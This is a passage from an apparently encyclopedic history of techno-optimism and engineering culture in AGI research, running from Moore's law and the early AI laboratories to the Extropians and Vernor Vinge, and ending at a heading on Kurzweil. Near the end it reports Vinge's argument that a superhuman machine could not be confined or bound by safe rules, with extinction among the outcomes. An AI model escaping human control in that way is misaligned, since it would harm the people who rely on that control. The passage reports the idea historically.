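# Techno-optimism and engineering culture in the building of artificial general intelligence

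## What engineering culture and techno-optimism are, and how they can shape a field

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work, from learning a new subject to running a research project. For decades most academic researchers in artificial intelligence avoided it as a goal. Those who pursued it very often trusted technology to improve the world and thought that the way to understand intelligence was to build it. By 2026 AGI had become an engineering project with budgets and deadlines. Perhaps their outlook brought that about, or perhaps money and rivalry would have led someone to pursue it anyway. Distinguishing these explanations requires careful definitions, because "optimism", "culture" and even "AGI" each have several meanings.

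### AGI as a question and as a target

The phrase "the full range of human intellectual work" leaves open whether the machine must match an ordinary adult or the best specialist in every field, and whether it must learn as quickly as a person does. People disagree on both, and companies have written their own answers into charters and contracts.

Two different attitudes underlie the definitions. A researcher can treat AGI as an open scientific question, asking what general intelligence is, whether it is one thing, and whether a machine could have it. A failed program then counts as a result, and nobody can predict when the answer will come, because nobody yet knows what it would look like. Alternatively, a group can treat AGI as a target. It writes a specification (a list of tasks, a test score, a share of paid jobs), works out what chips, electricity and staff it would need, raises the money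 and starts, and it then counts being late or over budget as failure.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, gave an example of the second attitude in an essay of September 2024. He wrote that the path to what he called the Intelligence Age is “paved with compute, energy, and human will”, compute being the calculation that goes into training or running a model. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), a close reading of Altman’s essay and of one by Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, picks out a shorter phrase of Altman’s, “deep learning worked”. Deep learning is the training of many-layered neural networks, and the phrase reduces decades of competing research programmes, contested decisions and enormous spending to a plain fact. It suggests that the question of whether the method works is closed, and that what remains is mostly to obtain supplies such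 as compute and energy.

The target attitude is reasonable if engineers already have a method that keeps improving as they add resources, because treating the problem as a mystery would then waste time. But the attitude assumes that they have such a method.

### Techno-optimism, and three claims that people run together

People mostly use "techno-optimism" loosely, as praise or as an insult. In his 2022 paper *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher tries to define it more precisely, as the stance that good outweighs bad, or will do so, and that technology is a key reason why. This stance is a set of beliefs and attitudes that a person maintains over time, rather than just a forecast. The strongest techno-optimists believe that good will certainly prevail by a wide margin, and that technology is both necessary and sufficient for this. The weakest believe only that good could prevail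 by a small margin, with technology as an important but not decisive help.

Anyone defending techno-optimism needs four premises: facts about the present or the future, values to judge those facts by, a judgment that the good outweighs the bad by those values, and a reason to credit technology with that result. An opponent can accept some of these and reject the rest. For instance, someone might accept that machines will one day do all paid work but deny that a world without jobs is good.

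Danaher's definition sets a fairly odd threshold, because it excludes anyone who expects technology to make the world much better but still bad on balance. Danaher accepts this because he considers mere improvement too low a bar (his example is a future just like the present, except that everyone gets an extra ice cream each week). But people deciding whether to fund, regulate or stop a technology usually want to know whether it will make things better or worse, not whether the world will be good on balance. The definition also depends on what is probable, so someone who thinks AI will most likely go very well, but sees a real chance that it kills everyone, may qualify as a moderate optimist, though most people would hesitate to call them one.

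Three separate claims tend to travel under the one name.

- **Technological progress is good.** This is a value judgement, and it is the part that Danaher’s definition captures.
- **Technological progress is inevitable.** This is a prediction, and it fits gloom as easily as hope: a person can think a technology unstoppable and dreadful.
- **Technological progress should go faster.** This is advice about speed, and neither of the other claims implies it.

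Danaher distinguishes optimism from inevitability. He concedes that optimists often lean towards inevitability, because human choices seem too messy to base hope on. His own modest defence of optimism relies on those choices instead. He argues that nobody can predict technology more than a few years out, so we have little reason to be confident that it will save us. But he thinks it is still reasonable to believe that a good outcome is possible, that it depends on people choosing sound goals and building the right institutions, and that believing this makes them more likely to do the work.

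An optimist of that kind might well want to slow down while the institutions catch up. To favor speed, an optimist must also believe that delay does more harm than haste, for example because people who die of a disease next year can't benefit from a cure found the year after. That may be true of only some technologies, and a general fondness for progress isn't enough to determine which ones.

The politics attached to techno-optimism change too. In *‘Change the World’ idealism is dying in Silicon Valley*, Jonathan Weber (2026) describes the optimism of the 1990s internet boom as part liberal, part libertarian and influenced by the counterculture. He contrasts it with a newer kind that combines faith in markets with American nationalism, and his main example is Marc Andreessen’s 2023 “Techno-Optimist Manifesto”. Weber edited a magazine in San Francisco during the boom and remembers that time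 fondly, so his piece is better evidence that the mood changed than that the old mood was as generous as he recalls.

### Engineering culture

Engineering culture consists more of habits than of beliefs. Engineers give more weight to a working system than to an argument, so when two of them disagree about whether something can be done, one of them tries it. They turn vague aims into numbers that everyone can track, and they work in short cycles of building, measuring and fixing. They welcome theory but can start without it, just as people built and sold steam engines well before a science of heat could explain them.

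These habits can cause problems that matter for AI. A metric can stop tracking the goal it was meant to measure. Engineers can build a system that works while having little idea why it does. And people used to looking for fixes can come to believe that every problem has a tractable technical solution. In *Do All Problems Have Technical Fixes?*, Robin Hill (2024) calls this belief tech solutionism and describes it as closely related to the belief that technology's advance is inevitable.

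Still, engineering habits and techno-optimism don't always occur together. An engineer can iterate quickly on a technology she fears, and many techno-optimists have never built anything.

### Promises that people organise themselves to keep

Scholars of science and technology use two concepts to explain how a shared picture of the future affects the present. The broader one is the sociotechnical imaginary. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, whom Barkett quotes, define imaginaries as “collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures” that advances in science and technology would make possible. Once an imaginary is established, the people who share it may stop noticing that other futures could happen.

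The sociology of expectations looks more closely at particular promises. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) argue that promises create momentum especially when a technology has yet to show any practical use and still needs investment. In *Promising technology*, Harro Van Lente (1993) makes the more specific claim that promises turn into requirements. If a laboratory says that a device will be ready in five years, a funder may write the date into a plan and a competitor may start a similar project. The laboratory is then under pressure to meet a date that began as a guess.

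Moore's law is the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, plotted five points showing the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. Adding components makes each one cheaper until defects ruin too many chips and the cost per component rises again. Chris Mack recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015) that the most economical number of components had been doubling yearly, and that Moore extended the trend for another decade, from about 64 components to about 65,000. His prediction was accurate to within a factor of two.

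In 1975 Moore changed the predicted rate to a doubling every two years. He later told Ethan Mollick (2006) that he didn't think anybody was planning a business around the law at that point. Within about ten years, the industry identified its own pace with the law. Disco and van der Meulen (2009) attribute the law's accuracy to companies, scientists and governments judging their own and one another's work by the predicted values and steering towards them, rather than to the technical procedures of chip making. Carver Mead, the Caltech engineer whom Moore credited with coining the name, said in a remark reprinted by Bits&Chips after Moore's death that "Moore's Law is really about people's belief in the future". Moore agreed that it had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

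Some of the authority of Moore's law came from how neatly it was presented. Mollick found that Moore's graph had no points between 1965 and 1968, because no chip of those years came near the line. Moore had said he was plotting only "complex" circuits. His business partner Robert Noyce reprinted the graph for a wider public in 1977 without that qualification, so readers saw nearly twenty years of unbroken growth. *The chips are down for Moore's law* (2016), published in *Nature*, reported that the industry would soon abandon its pursuit of the law, which it could do because the law was a goal rather than a law of nature.

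### Three routes from a culture to an outcome

A culture can affect a field by influencing who joins it. A grand promise attracts people who find it plausible and puts off people who find it silly, so a group can grow more convinced without anyone in it changing their mind. The kinds of work that respectable people are willing to do also change. Weber notes that start-ups long shunned military technology, but that by 2026 the sector drew more venture capital than any other except AI.

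Culture also determines what counts as the goal. By the early 1980s, Mollick reports, people in the chip industry read Moore's law as a rule about memory chips, which packed transistors most densely, and stopped including microprocessors in their graphs. Microprocessors later returned to the graphs, with speed as the measure. Each choice made some engineers' work look like progress and left other work out. AGI leaves far more room for such choices. A group that wants a machine to pass examinations, a group that wants one to replace office workers and a group that wants to know how minds work will hire different people and stop at different points.

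Founders' beliefs about a technology can also affect what kind of organisation they set up. Danaher observes that societies have several ways of selecting ideas. Markets select for profit, democracies for what majorities prefer, scientific institutions for results that replicate and persuade peers, and regulators for what fits the rules. None of them selects directly for making the world good. Founders who choose between a university department, a charity, a company and a government programme are therefore also choosing how their later work will be selected. They have little reason to give up normal ownership if they expect to build a normal product, but they might try a more unusual arrangement if they expect to build a machine that could upend the world.

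### Rival explanations, and how to tell them apart

None of this shows that culture explains very much. Profit, competition, state demand and technical opportunity are competing explanations, and all four apply to Moore's law, supposedly the model case of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Cheaper components were worth money whatever anyone believed about the future. Governments also spent heavily on chips early on. According to Mack's article in IEEE Spectrum, NASA and the US military were the only real customers for the first integrated circuits. Engineering improvements usually involve trade-offs, but for several decades smaller transistors were also faster and used less power.

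Mollick's case for competition is the most damaging to the simple story about belief. In the late 1970s a few American firms dominated memory chips, so trouble at those firms could delay the whole next generation. From 1976 to 1979 the Japanese government contributed about a quarter of a billion dollars, 40 per cent of the cost, to a joint research programme for the country's five main electronics companies. For the next generation of chip, most American firms tried ambitious new techniques and ran late. The Japanese firms upgraded their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they held three-quarters of the world market for that type of memory. After that, firms lost their customers if they fell behind the curve, and risked losing them if they tried to leap ahead of it.

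Competitive pressure would have worked even if nobody believed in Moore's law. But firms had to guess when their rivals' next chips would appear, and the shared curve gave them all the same guess. Competition seems to explain why firms had to meet a deadline, and their shared expectation helps explain how that deadline was set. Both may also shape the development of AGI, so it is worth asking what evidence could separate their effects.

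Choices that cost people money are the best evidence that they act on their beliefs. If people give up salary, revenue or control for a belief, profit is a poor explanation for what they did. But the sacrifice has to be large and hard to reverse, because people may make a small one just to improve their reputation or help with hiring.

Beliefs that people held before they could make money from them are also useful. A researcher who argued for AGI when it harmed her career was probably sincere, but her belief may not have had any influence. Many people hold unfashionable views, and historians remember the ones that somebody later funded. To show that an early belief mattered, one has to trace it to a company, a grant, a trained group of people or something else that would not have existed without it, or not so soon.

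The remaining test compares optimists and pessimists under the same pressures. If they build the same things at the same speed, belief probably has little effect, but if they behave differently, it has some.

Barkett's study of the Altman and Amodei essays comes close to a test of this kind. OpenAI and Anthropic have different cultures and attitudes to risk, and as competitors they have reason to sound different, but Barkett finds the same rhetorical moves in both essays. Each author denies being a prophet but makes prophecies anyway, presents AGI as the next step in a long history, acknowledges the risks without changing his forecast, and makes his own company seem indispensable without mentioning its commercial interests. Barkett concludes that the shared story comes at least partly from the two companies' position, but allows that imitation and market pressure may account for some of it.

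A sceptic would say that both men were only reassuring investors and regulators. Barkett replies that the essays do more than serve existing interests. They help to create the role of trusted steward of humanity's future, and then appear to express the interests that come with it. That may be so, but it is hard to see what observation would count against it. The comparison also rests on just two essays, from companies that are hardly independent because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Its main limit is that it covers only what the two men wrote. Companies can tell the same story about the future and still differ in what they build, what they refuse to sell and who has the power to stop them.

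## The first AI laboratories, 1955 to 1990: understanding by building

Artificial intelligence took its name from a funding application. In August 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, applied for money to hold a summer workshop. His co-applicants were Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the founder of information theory. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) outlined a two-month study by ten men, based on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The four applicants hoped to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves.

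The four expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a single summer. That was bold, but later writers have exaggerated it. Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, write that McCarthy expected machines with human-like general ability within a few months, but the proposal contains no such prediction. The four thought the computers of 1955 might be too slow and small to simulate the brain's higher functions, but that the bigger obstacle was “our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have”. On that view, a small group of gifted programmers could overcome the main obstacle without anything like the computing power that Altman wrote about in 2024.

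### A program as the test of a theory

If the Dartmouth conjecture is right, a good theory of a mental ability is precise enough to run on a computer, so a theorist can test it by writing the program. A vague theory can't be programmed, and if a program gives wrong answers, the programmer can look for the gap in the theory. This appealed especially to psychologists. Behaviourism, then the dominant school, had discouraged talk of thoughts and goals as unscientific, but now a psychologist could point to a goal in the code.

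In time this became a rule about what counts as understanding. Philip Agre, who took his doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist, wrote that computer scientists would “rather get it precise and wrong than vague and right” (quoted from his book in Joho the Blog's *Agre on minds and hands*, 2014). That preference makes some sense, because other people can find and fix a precise mistake.

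But a program's failure doesn't refute the conjecture, because a better program might succeed. A working program shows that one mechanism can do the task, but not that people do it that way. It may also work only because the builder chose an easy version of the task. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, from his 1971 MIT thesis, took typed English commands about a simulated table of coloured blocks. It could report whether anything was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than whatever supported it. Generations of students read its famous dialogue, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. Winograd later said that he had scripted the dialogue carefully and that the program never worked reliably, even with blocks.

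### Forecasts with dates

Early successes encouraged the builders to predict general success and to give dates for it. Herbert Simon, who had written a famous theorem-proving program with Allen Newell and Clifford Shaw, declared in 1960 that in “much less than 25 years” machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation. Haigh quotes this in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, and adds that Simon expected to duplicate the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade. In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Minsky wrote in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

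The deadlines for both of Simon's forecasts had passed by 1985. One of the most admired AI programs in commercial use then was XCON, which turned customers' orders for one make of computer into a correct list of parts and connections. It was useful, but it couldn't do anything else. Minsky's "generation" is harder to date, but by the early 1990s the field was in a deep slump.

How did such able people get this so wrong? Agre (1997), in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, gives a sympathetic answer. The early demonstrations were far more sophisticated than any previous mechanical account of the mind, and people who had stayed up many nights getting them to work felt entitled to extend that rate of progress for another few decades. They also had an argument that the goal was achievable: human beings are physical things, and they think, so a physical thing can think. That's a respectable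 argument for possibility, but it gives no date. (Equally, the missed dates show only that those methods didn't get there in time. They don't show that no method could.)

Haigh's explanation is less flattering. Early AI had almost nothing to sell, so researchers relied on persuading a few rich sponsors that spectacular success would come soon. This is probably partly right, but it doesn't fit well with how little the most important sponsor asked for.

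### The hackers and their patron

That sponsor was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a branch of the US Defense Department. During the 1960s, Haigh reports, ARPA was said to spend more on AI than the rest of the world put together, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. ARPA officials picked groups they knew, held no formal competition and required no specific results. J.C.R. Licklider, the first director of its computing office, came from a military contractor and had earlier taught at MIT. He gave MIT a great deal of money and eventually returned to run the ARPA-funded project that had absorbed Minsky's group. These ties were uncomfortably close, but backing people rather than specified projects also produced early computer graphics, time-sharing (which let many people use one machine at once) and the network that grew into the internet.

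ARPA's money protected an unusual culture in Minsky's laboratory. Steven Levy described it in his 1984 book *Hackers*, using the word in its older sense of people who program for the love of it. The hackers worked through the night, when they could have the machine to themselves, and judged one another by their code rather than by age or degrees. Levy drew a "hacker ethic" from their habits, which held that anyone should be able to use a computer and take things apart to learn how they work, that information should be free, and that people should mistrust authority. It also held that computers can change your life for the better, so engineering habits and techno-optimism did go together, at least among the hackers.

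The hackers took much less interest in who was paying. Levy wrote that a "very determined solipsism reigned" in the laboratory, even after protests against the Vietnam War led the staff to barricade themselves in. Minsky told him that military funding did less harm to the researchers' thinking than a grant from the Commerce or Education Department would have done.

Agre's experience gives this claim some support. For five years he lived on a fellowship from a foundation that existed to support military research but knowingly funded several students who opposed militarism. He spent many months reading phenomenology and literary theory alongside his technical work while the foundation, and later ARPA, paid him. Agre wrote that if AI was the military's servant, it “enjoyed a wildly indulgent master”. He thinks the arrangement lasted because both sides could use the same vocabulary. Researchers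 saw "planning" and "vision" as problems they had chosen freely, and officials could explain to their superiors how both would help to run a war.

So it's hard to explain the early pursuit of general intelligence by money alone. The laboratories could not have bought their computers without military support, but ARPA did not order anyone to build a thinking machine. The researchers already had that goal. Because ARPA asked for no particular results, nobody had to turn Simon's dates into a delivery schedule, the step that Van Lente thought made promises powerful.

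### Two critics and the replies they got

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then teaching at MIT, compared AI to alchemy in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, and he made the full case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He was attacking the Dartmouth conjecture. He argued that skilled people mostly don't follow rules, even unconscious ones. They see what matters in a situation because they have bodies, needs and long familiarity with the world. Anyone who tries to write this background down as a list of facts will never finish, because each fact needs further facts to settle when it is relevant. Dreyfus also rejected the idea that success on easy problems was a first step towards general intelligence, which he compared to saying that the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon.

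The most famous reply to Dreyfus was a chess game. He had reported in 1965 that chess programs still played badly. In 1967 a program by Richard Greenblatt, one of the MIT hackers, played respectably and beat him, to the delight of AI researchers. Dreyfus protested that he had described the programs of the day and had never called good machine chess impossible. The game couldn't settle the larger dispute, because chess has exact rules and nothing off the board matters, while Dreyfus's argument relied mostly on everyday situations where neither is true. Seymour Papert, who worked closely with Minsky, replied with a long memo accusing Dreyfus of a series of fallacies.

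Joseph Weizenbaum was harder to dismiss as an outsider, because he was a computer scientist at MIT. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's sentences into questions. People confided in it, and some psychiatrists saw it as a step towards automated therapy, which appalled him. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should not give machines certain work, such as judging court cases or treating the mentally ill, even if machines can do it, because it requires an understanding that comes from living a human life. He also wrote scathingly about compulsive programmers who spent nearly all their time in the computer room.

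McCarthy reviewed Weizenbaum's book under the title "An Unreasonable Book". He found it moralistic and incoherent, and warned that vehement but vague moralising invites abuse by people in authority. His review at least engaged with Weizenbaum's argument, which could not have been addressed by building a better program. A machine that handled everyday situations well would be evidence against Dreyfus, but it would make Weizenbaum's question more pressing.

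In lecture slides on the period, Haigh notes that AI researchers' growing concern in the 1970s with how to represent knowledge was partly a response to critics such as Dreyfus and Weizenbaum, who had called the field's focus on reasoning methods naive.

### The Lighthill report

Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician, cost the field more money than either of them. Britain's Science Research Council asked him to survey AI and published the result, with comments from other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973). According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), Lighthill praised factory automation and the use of computers in psychology and neurology, but was far more dismissive of "pure" research into machine intelligence. His chief technical complaint was combinatorial explosion. With ten choices at each step, there are ten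 billion possible ten-step plans, so a method that searches through possibilities can work well on a toy problem but fail on a real one.

The inquiry was not very independent. According to Haigh, the council commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in the country. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) confirms that the council gave Lighthill some initial direction, and shows that he had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. An engineer could say the same, so the most damaging attack on general AI drew on a value that many of its builders shared.

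McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* pointed out that Lighthill said he had no previous acquaintance with the field and cited authors but no specific papers. Lighthill divided the field into practical automation, brain research, and robot-building as a bridge between them. McCarthy objected that this scheme left out what he considered the main job, the study of problem-solving in its own right.

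British support for AI fell after the report. Many histories say that American support fell too, in a "first AI winter", but Haigh doubts that Lighthill had much to do with it. Also in 1973, Congress barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose, because of worries about the Pentagon's power over universities. The agency added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA, and attached more conditions to its grants. These changes hurt the famous laboratories most. Elsewhere the field grew quickly. The main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978.

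### Knowledge engineering

As open-ended funding became scarcer, some researchers turned to automating the judgment of specialists, a goal that was easier to explain to sponsors. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, led one such group at Stanford. Its first "expert system", Dendral, inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, and a later one, Mycin, diagnosed blood infections.

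Feigenbaum called the method knowledge engineering. As Haigh describes it, the engineer interviews an expert and turns the answers into rules, such as one linking certain findings in a patient to a certain microbe. The engineer loads the rules into an "inference engine", a program that chains them to reach a conclusion, and runs it on test cases. When the program gets a case wrong, the engineer traces the chain back to the faulty rule, asks the expert what is missing and corrects it. Feigenbaum held that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional. XCON, which the computer maker DEC used for its own orders, started with 480 rules. By the company's account, it and a sister program were cutting costs by over $40 million annually.

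Some builders were uneasy about the excitement. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) warned that the terms "artificial intelligence" and "expert system" had encouraged unrealistic expectations, and they used case studies to show which applications made sense. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Other companies that had bought software to save on experts had to hire new experts to maintain it.

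### An anthropologist in the laboratory

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied knowledge engineers during this boom. She joined Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory and, over an extended period, observed and interviewed engineers at several academic laboratories. The builders also had a part in the project. *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems* (Forsythe and Buchanan, 1989) describes pitfalls in how engineers questioned experts, and Forsythe wrote it with Bruce Buchanan, who had worked on Dendral and Mycin.

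One of her two main papers from 1993 is about what the engineers counted as knowledge. Roy's *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay for an MIT history course, summarises the contrasts she drew between the engineers and social scientists. The engineers thought it fairly obvious what knowledge was. They took it to be a set of rules that applied everywhere, which experts had in their heads and novices lacked. So they relied on interviews, often with a single expert, and accepted that person's description of the job as accurate. Social scientists would expect much of a doctor's knowledge to be tacit or to depend on the hospital's routines, and they would watch the doctor at work to see where practice differed from the description.

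Her other paper, *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), reports that the engineers saw real work as building systems and solving the intellectual problems involved. When describing their work, they tended to leave out the meetings, messages and upkeep that filled much of their day. Forsythe argued that they left out the same kinds of activity when they studied the experts, and that this helps to explain why expert systems tended to "fall off the knowledge cliff", failing badly on cases just outside their rules. The engineers considered this a purely technical problem.

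Forsythe's evidence for what the engineers assumed is good, because she could compare what they said with what they did. It's less clear that the assumptions caused the failures, since she had no comparable systems built by people who assumed otherwise. Roy offers another explanation. The engineers' tools accepted only formal rules, so perhaps the engineers came to think of knowledge as whatever could be written as such rules, while AI researchers with other tools had richer ideas of it. If so, the technology shaped the culture at least as much as the reverse.

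### An attempt at reform from within

Agre's evidence is a memoir of his own training. As a student he tried for several years to find an original thesis topic, but his ideas all turned into things the field had already done. So he began writing down episodes from his daily life in great detail, especially what he called "hassles", such as cutlery slipping into the waste disposal while he washed the dishes. He concluded from these notes that AI researchers had the wrong picture of ordinary activity. They thought people made a plan in their heads and then carried it out, whereas he found himself mostly responding to familiar surroundings as he went along.

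Agre's colleagues told him to prove his alternative with a program. If it was so good, they said, it would solve problems better than anyone else's, and everybody would believe him. Agre often encountered an explicit rule against criticising other people's work, under which the only legitimate argument was that “my system performs better than your system on problem X”.

Agre came to think that this protected existing ideas, although it sounds fair. Researchers used "planning" to mean a particular family of algorithms in a program, but when they talked about people it could mean any orderly behaviour. So when Agre denied that people live by plans, his colleagues thought he was denying any order in what people do. If he built a program without a planner, they could always say that it really had plans and was nothing new.

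Agre and his fellow student David Chapman did build programs, including Pengi, which was mostly Chapman's work. It played a video game by choosing each action based on what was currently in view. It played reasonably well, and researchers cited it widely. Agre suspected that the citations were partly due to the military's new interest in autonomous battlefield robots. He later decided that Pengi repeated some of the confusions it was meant to escape, since it viewed its world from above and had no body in it. He gave up on a revolution in AI and argued for a "critical technical practice", in which researchers would treat a technical dead end as a clue to mistaken ideas. *Making AI Philosophical Again* (Masis, 2025) describes this as treating AI as a mathematised kind of philosophy, not merely as engineering.

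Agre acknowledges that a memoir by one dissident could easily be unfair. But he and Forsythe worked at different universities with different methods, and both found people who saw a working system as the real product of research and had trouble recognising much else. Agre still thought building was an important way to learn about the world, but he objected to requiring it of anyone who wanted to be heard.

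### Why the field went narrow

During the 1970s, researchers using the general methods of the 1960s found that many of their central problems, including some in planning, learning and game playing, belonged to classes for which no known method stayed fast as the problem grew. They also learned that a program needs a huge amount of background knowledge to follow even a simple conversation. Restricting the subject eased both difficulties, because a smaller world has fewer possibilities to search and fewer facts to write down. In *Expert Systems and Robotics* (1988), Isenhour and Marshall, two chemists who used the results, wrote that researchers looked for general methods and failed, tried general knowledge with limited progress, and then settled on high-quality knowledge of very limited areas. Doug Lenat was the main exception to this narrowing. His Cyc project set out to write down everyday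 knowledge by hand, an effort he estimated at about 2,000 person-years, so that the program could learn the rest by reading.

Funding pushed research in the same direction, this time with deadlines. In 1983, as Feigenbaum warned that Japan's Fifth Generation computing project could overtake the United States, DARPA returned to AI with its Strategic Computing Initiative. It won over Congress by promising direct military uses, including a self-driving vehicle. That promise became a requirement, and DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987. Speech recognition, which Haigh counts among the parts of the programme that went well, suited the new conditions better because DARPA could give every team the same recordings and count the errors.

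The builders' own standards made this change easier. They settled arguments by comparing how well their systems did on a particular problem, so they needed problems they could score, and they had no such problem for general intelligence. Voss and Jovanović complain that these contests reward the programmer's ingenuity in solving one problem, while the machine gains no general ability to solve others. Voss has a stake in this criticism because he works for a company with a rival approach, but Winograd's judgment of SHRDLU supports it.

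Researchers also had careers to protect. At a 1984 conference panel, Drew McDermott of Yale imagined a worst case in which the big programmes collapsed, the start-ups failed and everybody hurriedly renamed their research to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". He thought this unlikely, but much of it was happening by the end of the decade. Researchers who trained neural networks, which the AI textbooks of the time ignored or dismissed, were calling their work machine learning or pattern recognition.

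## Futurists, the internet boom and the term AGI, 1988 to 2009

By 1990 an academic who wanted a career in AI had good reasons to avoid discussing machines as intelligent as people. Most of those who kept discussing them had no academic career in AI to protect. They were novelists, inventors and philosophy students, joined later by a few people who had made money on the internet. They built very little that worked, but they argued about the goal in public, named it and found money for people who wanted to pursue it.

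### From communes to computers

In the 1960s many young Americans saw computers as tools of the army and big business, but by the 1990s a similar group thought computers would set people free. Fred Turner, who teaches communication at Stanford, traced this change in his 2006 book *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*. His central figure is Stewart Brand, who started the *Whole Earth Catalog* in 1968 as a guide to tools and books for people setting up communes. It opened with the line “We are as gods and might as well get good at it”.

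Turner separates the activists who marched against the Vietnam War from the commune-builders, who hoped that good tools and a changed consciousness would make politics unnecessary. When the communes failed, Brand's circle placed this hope in computers instead. Prompted by Levy's book about hackers, Brand organised a gathering of them in 1984. A year later he helped start the WELL, an early online community. Kevin Kelly, who had edited one of Brand's magazines, became the first executive editor of *Wired* in 1993. Turner also found that the commune-builders had borrowed much of their thinking from the military research culture they seemed to reject, including its use of informal teams and its habit of describing everything from radar to society as an information-processing system.

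Early in the boom, the London academics Barbrook and Cameron gave a more critical account in their essay "The Californian Ideology" (1995), later reprinted in *The Internet Revolution*. They argued that Silicon Valley had reconciled the hippies' love of freedom with the entrepreneur's love of markets through technological determinism, the belief that technology drives society whatever people decide. If the network was going to liberate everyone anyway, nobody had to choose between hippie ideals and making money. Barbrook and Cameron also pointed out how much public money had gone into the computers and networks that these believers in free markets were celebrating. Silicon Valley's boosters called them "looney lefties". The essay was a polemic, though Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, found Barbrook ambivalent about California rather than simply dismissive.

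Both accounts help explain why readers in the 1990s would believe large claims about computers. They explain less about AGI, because most internet enthusiasts wanted to connect people rather than replace them.

### The Extropians

A much smaller group made superhuman intelligence part of a philosophy of life. Max More and Tom Morrow (both chosen surnames) started the magazine *Extropy* in California in 1988, and later added an institute and an email list. They meant "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the tendency towards disorder. The Extropians were transhumanists, who think humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits, and they strongly disliked government. Their principles in the early 1990s were boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order, abbreviated as BEST DO IT SO.

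More used "dynamic optimism" to mean a habit of looking for solutions and acting on them. He contrasted this with trusting that things would turn out well, so his version is fairly close to the modest optimism that Danaher defends. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* describes a tradition of "up wing" thought that treats technology as a way out of political and ethical disputes altogether. The Extropians fit that description, although their alternative to politics looked a lot like libertarianism, which is itself a political position.

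They are important mainly because of who read their email list. Subscribers included the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a teenager from Chicago called Eliezer Yudkowsky. They debated AI, space settlement and mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) when few universities would have held a seminar on these subjects.

### Vinge's singularity

The argument that most impressed these readers came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

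Vinge argued that steady improvement in computer hardware could lead to greater-than-human intelligence through an AI program, a large network that “wakes up”, or a very close link between a person and a computer. Biologists might also find a way to improve the brain directly. The greater intelligence would then speed up invention, and could invent a still greater intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good had published this last idea in the 1960s, observing that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Vinge compared the change to the rise of humankind. People can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can test them by letting animals live or die. A mind that ran such tests faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. He called the event a singularity because existing models of the future would stop working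 at that point.

The argument's weak point is the step from "smarter" to "much smarter". Suppose the first machine improves on its designers, and each later generation gains half as much as the one before. The machines would keep improving forever, but their total gain would never exceed twice the first. A runaway requires each improvement to make the next one easier by more than the remaining problems get harder. Vinge offered an analogy for this but no evidence.

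Vinge was more careful about hardware. He reported that at a 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines, most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. At Moore's rate of one doubling every two years, a factor of a thousand takes about 20 years and a factor of ten billion takes about 66. Vinge wrote that if neurons do that much, hardware progress might level off before closing the gap, and there might never be a singularity.

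But he thought that if it could happen, it would. A law against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage. He also doubted that people could confine a superhuman machine or give it rules strict enough to be safe, since competitors would build less restricted ones. He listed human extinction among the possible results, and despite his “rampant technological optimism” he admitted that he might be more comfortable watching these events from a distance of a thousand years. He was far from sure the singularity would be good, but the best-known argument for it was his prediction that competition would make it almost inevitable, whether or not anyone shared his philosophy.

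A slightly changed version of the paper appeared in *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine descended from Brand's catalog.

### Kurzweil's curves

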